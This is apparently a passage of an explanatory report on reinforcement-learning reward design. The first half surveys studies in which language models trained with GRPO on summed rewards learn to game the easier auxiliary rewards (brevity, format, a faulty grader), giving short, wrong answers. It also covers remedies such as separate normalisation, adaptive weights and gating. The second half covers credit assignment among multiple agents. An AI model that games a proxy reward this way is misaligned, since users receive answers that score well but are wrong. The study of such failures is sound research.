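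Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking. They define it as occurring when any policy that maximises the combined reward has less true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. If the true reward is itself a weighted sum, with weights w_P for the primary reward and w_A for the auxiliary one, hacking occurs in their model exactly when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. The shortcut would therefore be the better policy for a designer who really valued correctness and brevity equally.

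Each reward in this example is meaningful, but their sum mistakenly gives equal weight to two things that the designer values unequally. With the true weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the training reward, attempts would have the higher average reward. The work's more surprising result is that GRPO can favour the shortcut even when the weights are right.

### Why smaller weights do not reliably help

Policy gradient, the basic method that GRPO modifies, optimises the average reward. If no response can earn both rewards, it favours attempts whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is less than ρ. The table compares this limit with the largest safe weight that Li and colleagues calculated for GRPO with groups of eight.

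| Success rate ρ | Policy gradient | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any below 1 | Any below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None, down to 0.001 |

GRPO tolerates larger auxiliary weights than policy gradient on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it can fail at every weight tested. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the auxiliary weight is 0.1. Attempts then earn 0.3 on average and shortcuts earn 0.1, so the reward correctly favours attempts. But an agent that starts with 60% shortcuts and 10% attempts answers correctly only 3% of the time, and about 78% of its groups contain no correct answer. In those groups, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as in the example with four answers, and the agent learns to take shortcuts.

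This is a failure to learn rather than an error in the reward, but more training of the same kind will not fix it. The problem is harder to avoid when the prompts vary in difficulty, because a weight that is safe for easy prompts may be unsafe for hard ones.

Experiments with language models give some support to this account. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and a second for negative answers. At every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the second reward, the model ended up giving almost only negative answers, and its accuracy was 2–3%, compared with 31% when they rewarded correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed this collapse. The larger Qwen3-4B avoided it at a weight of 0.1, so the safe weight also depends on the model.

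Liu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model went over the limit. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, a clear change appeared only when the weight was reduced to 0.25. A designer who adjusts the weight in small steps might therefore conclude that the weight has no effect.

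### What happened to language models

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The increase came from the format and length rewards, which together rose from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. The model had learned to write short, properly formatted answers that were mostly wrong. Its average accuracy on three maths benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after.

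Li and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons. In one, they trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on difficult maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They then tested it on 1,498 new problems. The main measure, pass@4, is the proportion of problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
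|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness × 0.9 plus brevity × 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Brevity rewarded only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the summed rewards, the model stopped showing its working and just stated an answer. For example, one problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens when trained on correctness alone, but gave the wrong answer, 1, in eight tokens when trained on the sum.

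The untrained model scored lower than the model trained on the summed reward, probably because responses were limited to 512 tokens. It used 497 tokens on average, so it must often have run out of space. A fairer comparison is with the model trained on correctness alone. The model trained on the sum had about two-thirds fewer successes than that one.

However, the last column shows that training on the sum produced more answers that were both correct and short than training on correctness alone. A designer who had no use for long answers, even correct ones, would prefer the summed reward. The result is a failure only if a correct but long answer is worth much more than a short but wrong one, as it usually is in mathematics.

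Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming problems, with one reward for passing every test and another for running in under 60 milliseconds. Training Qwen3-4B on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.593 and an average running time of 486 milliseconds. Training it on the sum of the two rewards cut the average time to 63 milliseconds but lowered pass@4 to 0.350. Rewarding speed only in correct programs gave a pass@4 of 0.595 and an average time of 434 milliseconds. With only 185 test problems, differences of two or three percentage points between methods mean little.

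All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments were artificial, but some were more realistic than others. A developer might well reward brevity or speed, but two of the other rewards were deliberately flawed. Li and colleagues rewarded a maths model for negative answers to imitate a faulty grader. They also rewarded programs that finished in under 3 milliseconds, although no correct program in their tests was that fast. When they added this reward to the one for correctness, Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the test problems, and 98% of its programs exited almost immediately. These cases show how quickly a faulty reward can dominate the sum, but only the experiments with the more realistic brevity and speed rewards test the claim that a sum can fail without a faulty reward.

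Accuracy did not collapse in every model. When Li and colleagues added a reward for using fewer than 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 because it learned to reason within that limit. It scored 0.766 when they rewarded only correctness and 0.627 when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, so most of the loss came from shorter reasoning. A larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters swung between very short and longer answers and finished with an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 when only correctness was rewarded.

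Liu and colleagues' model also did not collapse. The share of its AIME answers that exceeded the 4,000-token limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, while its accuracy fell only from 55.4% to 50.2%. On an easier benchmark, its accuracy rose slightly. Their limit was 20 times as long as the 200-token one, which allowed many more correct answers to earn the length reward as well.

The collapse that the theorem seems to predict in all these cases is what happens after unlimited training. The shortcut's lead shrinks as compatibility or the success rate rises. In one of Li and colleagues' calculations, with η at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, the shortcut took about a million updates to reach a probability of 99%. Training runs of a few hundred steps may end long before a slow collapse becomes visible. The theorem shows that training favours the shortcut, but a developer would need to measure how quickly the shortcut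 takes over.

According to Yuan and colleagues, a model that has settled on a shortcut does not recover because it produces too few good answers to learn from. They call this shortcut lock-in. One of Li and colleagues' runs, which trained Qwen3-4B, fits this explanation well. It used a method that reduces the weight on brevity once more than half the answers are short. The weight reached zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone, but the model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222.

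The model's accuracy on a single answer was 0.206, almost the same as its pass@4, so it was probably repeating nearly the same answer each time. If all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so removing a bad incentive may not undo the behaviour it produced.

A penalty for moving away from the original model did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tried a KL penalty at two strengths on Qwen. The weaker penalty did not prevent the collapse, and the stronger one, 100 times as large, stopped the model from learning much. An intermediate strength might have worked better, and *Correlated Proxies* recommends a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty.

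### Normalising each reward separately

If GRPO loses information by adding rewards before normalising them, one remedy is to normalise each reward first. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating a separate advantage for each reward and then adding the advantages.

The MO-GRPO paper focuses mainly on rewards with different scales. It proves that, in very large groups, if a reward is uncorrelated with the others, its correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first. With MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71. For K uncorrelated rewards, MO-GRPO makes each correlation 1/√K, or 0.32 for ten rewards, so the influence of every reward, including the most important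 one, falls as more are added.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Llama-3.2-3B trained with ordinary GRPO learned to get a high readability score by writing in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

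The readability measure was faulty because it gave high scores to text in the wrong language. In a similar experiment with Chinese, ordinary GRPO produced non-Chinese text 69% of the time. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for such text to the measure, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge then preferred the GRPO translations 71.5% of the time, nearly as often as the MO-GRPO ones (74%). Correcting the reward solved most of the problem in this case, but a designer has to find a flaw before correcting it.

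#### GDPO

"GDPO" is named after its method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, which also normalises each reward separately. The method then normalises the combined advantages across the whole training batch, so that they do not grow as more rewards are added. Before the batch step, the separate advantages in the four-answer example add up to 0.15 for answer A and −0.15 for answer B, so the method can distinguish a correct answer from a tidy one. But answer C, which is short, formatted and wrong, still has by far the highest advantage, at 2.15.

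Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO, and 29.4% after training with GDPO, so GDPO mainly avoided a drop in accuracy. The model also exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO than with GRPO.

They also tried removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation without normalising the rewards separately. In a tool-calling test of a small model, averaged over five runs, this left accuracy almost unchanged, but the model never produced the required format. Li and colleagues likewise found that equal weights led to collapse without the division, as their theorem predicts. They did not test unequal weights without the division, although in their model that combination prevents collapse whenever the auxiliary weight is small enough for the task's difficulty.

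#### Why the papers disagree about MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues report that MO-GRPO avoids reward hacking, but in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment it did no better than a simple sum of rewards. Qwen3-4B trained with MO-GRPO again gave nine-token answers, with a pass@4 of 0.217.

The two groups tested different problems. The translation rewards were continuous scores that varied by different amounts, and the original model already translated reasonably well. MO-GRPO corrected the imbalance in scale. In the brevity experiment, both rewards were already 0 or 1, but one was much easier to earn, and giving them equal influence does not remove that advantage.

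The theorem in "Multi-Reward Hacking" does not cover MO-GRPO, which sometimes does better than GRPO in the two-reward model. From the starting point described earlier, with ρ at 0.9, MO-GRPO collapsed to the shortcut when η was 0.1 but kept attempting the task when η was 0.2. GRPO collapsed in both cases. From a different starting point, MO-GRPO also collapsed when η was 0.2. Separate normalisation can therefore help when many responses earn both rewards, but it does not always prevent collapse.

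Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment fits this middle position. With the same model, rewards and equal weights, average accuracy was 37.5% with GRPO, 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO. The algorithm made a large difference, but all three results were below the model's 55.9% before training.

### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues propose adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), which keeps the sum but updates its weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average score is below that of the others, if its scores vary a lot, or if it has stopped improving. AMRP calculates a number for each of these conditions, multiplies the three numbers, and rescales the results so that the average weight is 1.

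Suppose the accuracy reward averages 0.1, while the format and length rewards each average 0.95. With Yuan and colleagues' default settings, the first condition alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each. A correct answer that fails the format and length checks then earns 2.6, and a wrong answer that passes both earns 0.4. With equal weights, the wrong answer would earn twice as much as the correct one.

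In the maths experiment, AMRP raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7% with GRPO and produced smaller gains with GDPO and PPO. A fixed sum that gave accuracy twice the weight of every other reward reached only 45.9%. When the task was to answer factual questions and cite sources, AMRP raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 out of 100 and its citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4.

The gains were much smaller, about half a point, when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These three mostly rose and fell together, so equal weights worked well. This agrees with the evidence above that correlated objectives are easier to combine.

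The maths results also involved a substantial trade-off. Average format and length scores fell from about 94 to about 70, and the average over all three measures fell from 75.4 to 66.8. AMRP is therefore an improvement only if accuracy matters more than the other two. Its three conditions don't identify the most important objective, so if the hardest reward to earn were also the least important, AMRP would still tend to give it the most weight. A designer can prevent this by setting a preferred ratio in advance, but that again requires knowing the right priorities.

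### Rewarding the easy objective only when the hard one is met

Another remedy is to give the easy reward only to answers that also meet the harder objective. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were both correct and within the limit. With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than before training. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Adjusting the weight on length also had a more predictable effect after this change.

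Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating (TAG). With one auxiliary reward, the training reward is

R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary reward, and λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. When λ is 1, a correct and short answer earns 1, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, and every wrong answer earns 0. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same reward as Liu and colleagues' correctness reward plus their conditional length reward. GRPO ignores constant factors, so the two are interchangeable when correctness is either 0 or 1.

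In the two-reward model with η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, an attempt now earns 0.505 on average and a shortcut earns 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1, the probability of an attempt tends to 1 from any starting point, for any positive λ. In the example with four answers, gating on correctness gives answer A an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

Requiring both rewards is not enough. When Li and colleagues used the lower of the two rewards, so that only a correct and short answer received any, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.219, about the same as with a sum. In the model, an attempt and a shortcut are equally likely to receive both rewards, so this rule gives the agent no reason to attempt the task. Gating avoids the problem by giving some reward for a correct but long answer.

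Gating still lowered pass@4 in the brevity experiment, by about five percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone. About 37% of the gated model's answers were short and wrong. The gate gives no reward for brevity in a wrong answer, but it does not penalise it either, so training does little to encourage longer reasoning on problems the model cannot solve. Changing λ had little effect on accuracy, which for Qwen3-1.7B stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 when only correctness was rewarded.

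#### Choosing the anchor

The designer has to decide which reward acts as the gate, or anchor. Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone, then choosing the reward that changes its answers least from the original model's. Their theory is that a reward with an easy exploit will push the model towards strange behaviour. In the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the auxiliary rewards changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did, so the procedure always chose correctness.

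In all of these tests the designers already knew that correctness was the primary objective, so the procedure only confirmed what they knew. It could also choose an unimportant objective, since a reward may change the model very little just because the original model already scores well on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

Gating also assumes there is one primary objective. If Ana's reward were the gate for the robot that does chores for Ana and Ben, the robot would earn nothing for helping Ben until it had helped Ana. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several primary objectives, or none, to future work.

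#### Separate policies

Developers can also avoid a combined training reward by training a separate policy on each reward. Alexandre Ramé and others blend the parameters of models trained on different rewards, so that the trade-off can be chosen after training. Li and colleagues mention this method but did not test whether it prevents the shortcuts described here. Blending might not help, because a model trained only on brevity can end up giving nine-token answers, and that tendency would carry over into the blend.

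### Adding a third reward

A sum becomes more vulnerable to a shortcut as designers add rewards that the shortcut can earn. If correctness has a weight of 1 and each auxiliary reward has a weight of 0.25, a wrong answer that earns four auxiliary rewards scores as much as a correct answer that earns none, and one that earns five scores more. Designers therefore have to consider the total of the auxiliary weights, even when each is small. Gating avoids this problem because a wrong answer earns nothing, however many auxiliary criteria it meets.

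Li and colleagues tested three rewards at once: correctness, brevity and negative answers. Training Qwen3-4B on their sum produced answers that were almost all short and negative, with an accuracy of 1.8%. The reward for negative answers had already reduced accuracy to 3.4% without the brevity reward, so adding brevity could lower it only slightly further. With gating, accuracy was 45.2% with both auxiliary rewards, compared with 43.8% with brevity alone. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, gated accuracy fell from 28.2% with brevity alone to 25.5% with both. These differences are close to the measurement noise of about two percentage points.

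A third reward did much less harm in Liu and colleagues' programming experiment. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on the share of tests passed and a conditional length reward, then added a reward for code that ran without errors. With GRPO, the error rate fell on all four benchmarks, in one case from 14.1% to 3.9%. The share of tests passed rose on three benchmarks and fell slightly on the fourth, but the model exceeded the length limit more often on three of the four. With GDPO, the share of tests passed fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

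The results of these experiments probably differ more because of which rewards were combined than because of how many there were. Code has to run before it can pass a test, so the reward for error-free code mostly supports the main objective. A reward for negative answers conflicts with the main objective on about 95% of the maths problems. None of the four papers trains a language model on more than three rewards, and Ichihara and colleagues used three rewards only in a simple simulated choice between 50 actions. Claims about how a sum of ten or twenty rewards behaves in this kind of training are therefore still largely extrapolation.

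## What changes as the number of agents grows

A group of agents can do badly even when the designer has only one objective and can measure it exactly. The designer still has to solve the credit assignment problem and choose a reward for each agent. David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and their colleagues at NASA studied two requirements for these rewards in their work on "collective intelligence". The first, factoredness, is that an agent that raises its private reward also raises the global reward. The second, learnability, is that an agent can tell how its own actions affect its private reward.

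### Factoredness

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, whenever any one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, that agent's private reward and the global reward both rise, both fall or both stay the same. This is the multi-agent counterpart of unhackability, except that the two rewards must also agree on ties.

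A system can also be partly factored. Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that counts agreements:

F_i = (number of pairs with [g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0) / (number of all pairs)

Here z and z′ are two joint actions, g_i is agent i's private reward and G is the global reward. The product is positive when both rewards rise or both fall. Kim and colleagues write the formula for all pairs of joint actions, but it matches the original definition only if the two joint actions in each pair differ in agent i's action alone.

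In the three-room house with two robots, each robot's private reward is the value of its own room (attic 1, bedroom 2, kitchen 3), and the global reward counts each clean room once.

| Other robot's room | Global reward if this robot takes the attic | The bedroom | The kitchen | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Bedroom | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Kitchen | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 of 3 |

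The rewards agree on six of the nine pairs, so factoredness is 67%. The other three conflict because the private reward does not depend on whether the other robot is already in the room.

The formula counts a tie as a failure, which makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. With a third robot, factoredness falls to 44%, but the share of pairs in outright conflict stays at one third. The fall comes entirely from ties, where the robot's choice between two rooms no longer affects the global reward.

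### Learnability

The designer could make any system factored by giving every agent the global reward. The drawback is that each agent's reward then depends on what everyone else does. Learnability measures this as a ratio of signal to noise:

λ_i = (average change in g_i when agent i acts differently) / (average change in g_i when the other agents act differently)

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes the ratio as a measure of how easily an agent can detect the "echo" of its own behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer intend it to guide the choice between private rewards, not to predict fully how well an agent will learn.

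The robots' private reward has perfect learnability because it depends only on the robot's own room, but it is only 67% factored. The global reward is fully factored, but the reward for a robot that stays in the attic varies between 1 and 4 as the other robot moves.

### Two ways in which numbers hurt

A public-goods game shows how extra agents can damage either property. The calculations in this part are worked examples, not experimental results.

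Each agent has one unit of money, which it can keep or contribute. The game multiplies each contribution by 3 and shares the result equally among all n agents. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 3/n, so its own reward changes by 3/n − 1. The global reward, which is the sum of everyone's money, rises by 2 for any n.

In a group of two agents, contributing changes the individual's reward by +0.5, so the private reward is factored. In a group of four, the change is −0.25, and factoredness drops to zero. The same rule for sharing the money fails in the larger group because each agent's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, while the cost to the contributor stays the same. Adding agents would do no harm if the multiplier grew in proportion to n.

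A designer who checks only the overall correlation between an agent's private reward and the global reward could miss a conflict over the agent's own choices. In one example with four agents and two actions each, there are 16 joint actions, which form 120 pairs. The two rewards rank 73 of these pairs in the same order and 20 in opposite orders, and at least one reward is tied in the other 27. Their linear correlation is 0.76, yet they conflict on all eight pairs that differ only in that agent's action.

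The private rewards in this game also add up to the global reward, so any change that makes every agent better off must raise the total. Wolpert and Tumer use rush-hour traffic to explain why this is not enough to align the agents. Each driver wants a short journey, and the global objective is the sum of those wishes, yet drivers who each try to shorten their own journey still clog the road. No driver can choose a change for everyone at once, so the reward has to be right for changes that one agent makes alone.

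If the designer instead gives every agent the global reward, contributing raises an agent's reward by 2 for any n, but the agent has to detect this gain among the effects of the other agents' choices. Suppose each other agent independently contributes half the time. Each then adds either 0 or 2 to the global reward, with a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the noise from the n − 1 other agents has a standard deviation of √(n − 1).

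An agent can average out this noise by trying each action m times. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2(n − 1)/m. To estimate the gain of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, the agent therefore needs m = 8(n − 1) trials of each action.

| Agents | Contributor's own gain when the agents share the proceeds | Gain in global reward | Noise in the global reward | Trials of each action |
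|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 | +2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | −0.25 | +2 | 1.7 | 24 |
| 101 | −0.97 | +2 | 10 | 800 |

All the agents can learn from the same trials, so 101 agents don't need 101 times 800 trials. The noise would grow faster if the other agents' choices rose and fell together, and it would shrink as they settled on fixed behaviour. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same linear growth in variance for teams that train on a shared reward with a version of GRPO.

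### Difference rewards

Difference rewards aim to keep the correct order while removing the noise. Agent i's difference reward is

D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default).

The subtracted term depends on the other agents but not on agent i's action. If only agent i changes its action, the term stays the same, so D_i changes by exactly as much as G. The reward is therefore factored for any default and any number of agents. Wolpert and Tumer prove more generally that a private reward is factored exactly when it always increases with the global reward, provided the other agents' behaviour is held fixed.

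How much noise the subtraction removes depends on how the agents' contributions combine. If they are added together, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. In the public-goods game, with keeping the money as the default, the difference reward is 2 for contributing and 0 for keeping. It has no noise for any number of agents, so one trial of each action is enough to compare them.

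At the other extreme, suppose n robots must lift a sofa together, and the global reward is 100 if they all lift and 0 otherwise. If the default action is "do not lift", the subtracted term is always 0, so the difference reward equals the global reward and removes no noise.

#### The wonderful-life and aristocrat rewards

Wolpert and Tumer named one version the wonderful-life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. This version replaces the agent's action with a fixed default, such as being absent. The aristocrat utility instead subtracts the average global reward over the actions the agent might have taken. The table compares the two utilities for one cleaning robot when the other robot is in the kitchen.

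| This robot's room | Global reward | Wonderful-life reward (default: idle) | Aristocrat reward (all rooms equally likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The rooms rank in the same order in all three columns. Tumer and Wolpert say in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the aristocrat reward has the best learnability of any difference reward, under some approximations that they consider harmless. Its advantage in the house is small. If both robots choose rooms at random, the other robot's choices produce an average variance of 1.26 in the global reward, 1.04 in the wonderful-life reward and 0.96 in the aristocrat reward. Most of the noise remains because the value of a room depends on where the other robot is.

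The wonderful-life reward is often easier to calculate because it needs only one alternative instead of an average. But the designer has to pick the default, and some defaults work better than others. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, simulated 100 people choosing among formats for their home music systems. The group did better when the default was owning every format than when it was owning none, although both rewards were factored.

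#### Why a reward cannot be perfect on both counts

Perfect learnability requires a private reward that depends only on the agent's own action. Such a reward ranks the agent's actions in one fixed order, but the best action often depends on what the others do. For example, a cleaning robot choosing between the kitchen and the bedroom should pick whichever room the other robot is not in, so no fixed order is always right.

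A reward can have both properties when the right order never changes, as in the public-goods game. Otherwise the designer has to compromise. Wolpert and Tumer recommend giving more weight to factoredness as training approaches an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its action alone. A noisy reward mostly slows learning, but a badly factored one can make the group settle into the wrong equilibrium.

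### Experiments with 20 to 1,000 agents

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors adds y × exp(−y/6) to the global reward. This contribution is highest at six visitors and close to zero when the bar is packed. With so many agents, the best plan is to send six to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, for a global reward of about 13.2.

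The experiments compared three private rewards: an equal share of the reward for the night the agent attended, the global reward, and the wonderful-life reward. In a typical run, the global reward averaged 3.25 with equal shares, 6.01 when every agent trained on the global reward, and 13.05 with the wonderful-life reward. Agents trained on the global reward eventually reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the wonderful-life reward. In another version, where only one night counted, training on the global reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as with the wonderful-life reward.

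The formula for a night's reward helps explain the difference. Suppose every night has 24 visitors. An equal share gives each visitor about +0.018, although each visitor's presence lowers the night's total by 0.058. An agent that moves to another night raises its attendance to 25 and gets a smaller share, so nobody moves. Under the wonderful-life reward, the agent's reward rises from −0.058 to −0.052 if it moves, because an extra visitor does less damage on a more crowded night. These moves gradually fill one night and relieve the crowding on the other six.

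Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in the one-night version. After 2,000 weeks, agents trained on the global reward did well in small groups and worse in large ones. The wonderful-life reward worked about equally well at every size, and equal shares did badly at every size. The bar suits difference rewards unusually well because agents affect each other only through attendance and each agent can calculate its reward from attendance on the night it chose.

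Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari found a similar gap with only 20 agents, each of which chose a bin for one item, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents learning from the wonderful-life reward used 3.5 bins on average, compared with 7.8 for agents learning from the global reward. They came within one bin of the best result in 64% of runs, compared with none for the global reward. Combining the wonderful-life reward with simulated annealing, a standard search method, raised the 64% to 72%.

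Results were more mixed in the imperfect-objects experiment, where each agent controls one faulty measuring device and decides whether to include it in a set. The group tries to bring the set's average error as close to zero as possible. With 100 agents and 200 steps, Tumer and Wolpert got the best results from the aristocrat reward, while agents trained on the global reward struggled to learn. A simple search, which made random changes and kept those that helped, performed better than the global reward but worse than the aristocrat reward. The aristocrat reward's lead over this search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of about 20 with 1,000 devices.

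A larger group of devices can do better because there are more ways for their errors to cancel. Only agents using the aristocrat reward exploited this. With the wonderful-life reward, performance improved with group size at about the same rate as when devices were chosen at random, even though this reward is factored and usually easier to learn from than the global reward. The runs were short and the learning algorithm was very simple, so a longer experiment might have narrowed the gap.

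### Does the difficulty grow exponentially?

Papers often state that the difficulty of a multi-agent task grows exponentially with the number of agents, because n agents with a actions each have aⁿ joint actions. Agents Lab's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (2021), a blog post from a university research group, points out that this depends on what each additional agent adds. If each new agent is a robot with its own controls, the number of joint actions does grow exponentially. But a designer can also divide a fixed problem among more agents, in which case the number need not grow that way.

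For example, a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with two settings, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions. A single agent has to choose among all of them. If ten agents split the variables equally, each chooses among 2¹⁰⁰ actions, and with a thousand agents, each chooses between two. The total number of joint actions stays the same. With more agents, each agent's problem gets easier, but the agents have to coordinate.

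The number of joint actions is also a poor measure of how hard a task is to learn. A public-goods game with 101 agents has 2¹⁰¹ joint actions, but in the worked example the number of trials needed grows only in proportion to n − 1 under the global reward, and does not grow with n under the difference reward.

Some tasks do become exponentially harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose moving the sofa still takes every robot, but each robot near it can dust instead, which adds 1 to the global reward. A robot that tries to lift while all the others are dusting achieves nothing and loses the 1 it would have added by dusting. If each robot independently tries lifting 10% of the time, two robots will lift together once in 100 trials on average, but six will do so only once in a million.

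Difference rewards do not solve this problem, because the reward already ranks each robot's actions correctly given what the others are doing. Wolpert and Tumer prove that the equilibria of a factored system are local maxima of the global reward. All six robots dusting is such a maximum, with a reward of 6. Moving the sofa would earn 100, but every robot would have to switch at once, and factoredness only covers changes by one agent.

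Checking factoredness by brute force also becomes impractical, even though it only requires comparing joint actions that differ in one agent's action. Ten agents with two actions each have 5,120 such pairs, out of 523,776 pairs of joint actions. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of agents, so a designer with many agents needs to prove factoredness, as can be done for difference rewards, or check only a sample of these pairs.

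### Agents that learn at the same time

When an agent learns alone in a fixed environment, its old data stays valid. In a group, the other agents are part of the environment and change as they learn, so old data can become outdated. Researchers call this non-stationarity. For example, a robot may learn that the kitchen is the best room, but the kitchen may become the worst room once the other robot learns the same thing.

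Adding agents affects how the problem is defined as well as how the agents learn. According to the Agents Lab post, papers often define each agent's goal as maximising its own expected return, although that return is undefined until the other agents' policies are specified. A common solution is to look for a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's policy is a best response to the others. A group can be at an equilibrium and still be far from its best result, as in the sofa example.

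When agents' contributions simply add up, a difference reward removes both noise and non-stationarity, because the other agents no longer affect it. The reward is still correct at each moment when contributions interact, but an agent's best action keeps changing as the others learn. Tumer and Wolpert dealt with this by weighting recent data more heavily and letting only a few agents start learning at each step. They warn that performance can still get worse at first as agents begin learning.

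Another approach is to reweight old data by how likely the updated agents are to produce it. Deshmukh and colleagues show that the variance of these weights can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated, because the weights multiply. For instance, if each update multiplies the variance by 1.2, ten updates multiply it by about 6 and fifty by about 9,100. This growth comes from the reweighting, so designers can avoid it by using another method.

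### The cost of asking what would have happened

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs the value of a joint action that never took place. This value is easy to compute in the bar example, where the designer has a formula for the global reward. If the only way to get it is to run the task again, every agent needs its own reruns. With 12 recorded attempts, four agents and four reruns per agent per attempt, the designer needs 192 reruns.

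The alternative is to train a model to predict the global reward. Kim and colleagues note that this is difficult when there are many agents or when the value depends strongly on what they do together. Their method learns which features of an agent's observations reflect that agent's contribution and filters out the rest.

Deshmukh and colleagues developed COSAC, a method for agents that act one after another. It fits a simple model in which each agent's action adds a separate amount to the team's reward, then uses this model, rather than extra runs of the task, to estimate what other actions would have earned. The method extends the aristocrat reward to sequences, where an early action matters partly through its effect on later agents. In a team of language models that writes a program, the original aristocrat reward would give the planner no credit, because holding the later agents' outputs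 fixed leaves the final program unchanged.

The table compares COSAC with three other methods on simulated tasks with a known reward. Each method had the same number of reward evaluations. The values show how far each method fell short of the best possible reward on average during training, so lower is better.

| Agents | Shared reward | Shared reward with reweighted data | Reruns for each agent | COSAC |
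|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

With two agents, the plain shared reward is best. With ten, it does only slightly worse, even though its estimates of each agent's contribution become much noisier. The reruns do worst at every team size because they use up so much of the budget. These tests therefore support individual credit only for larger teams.

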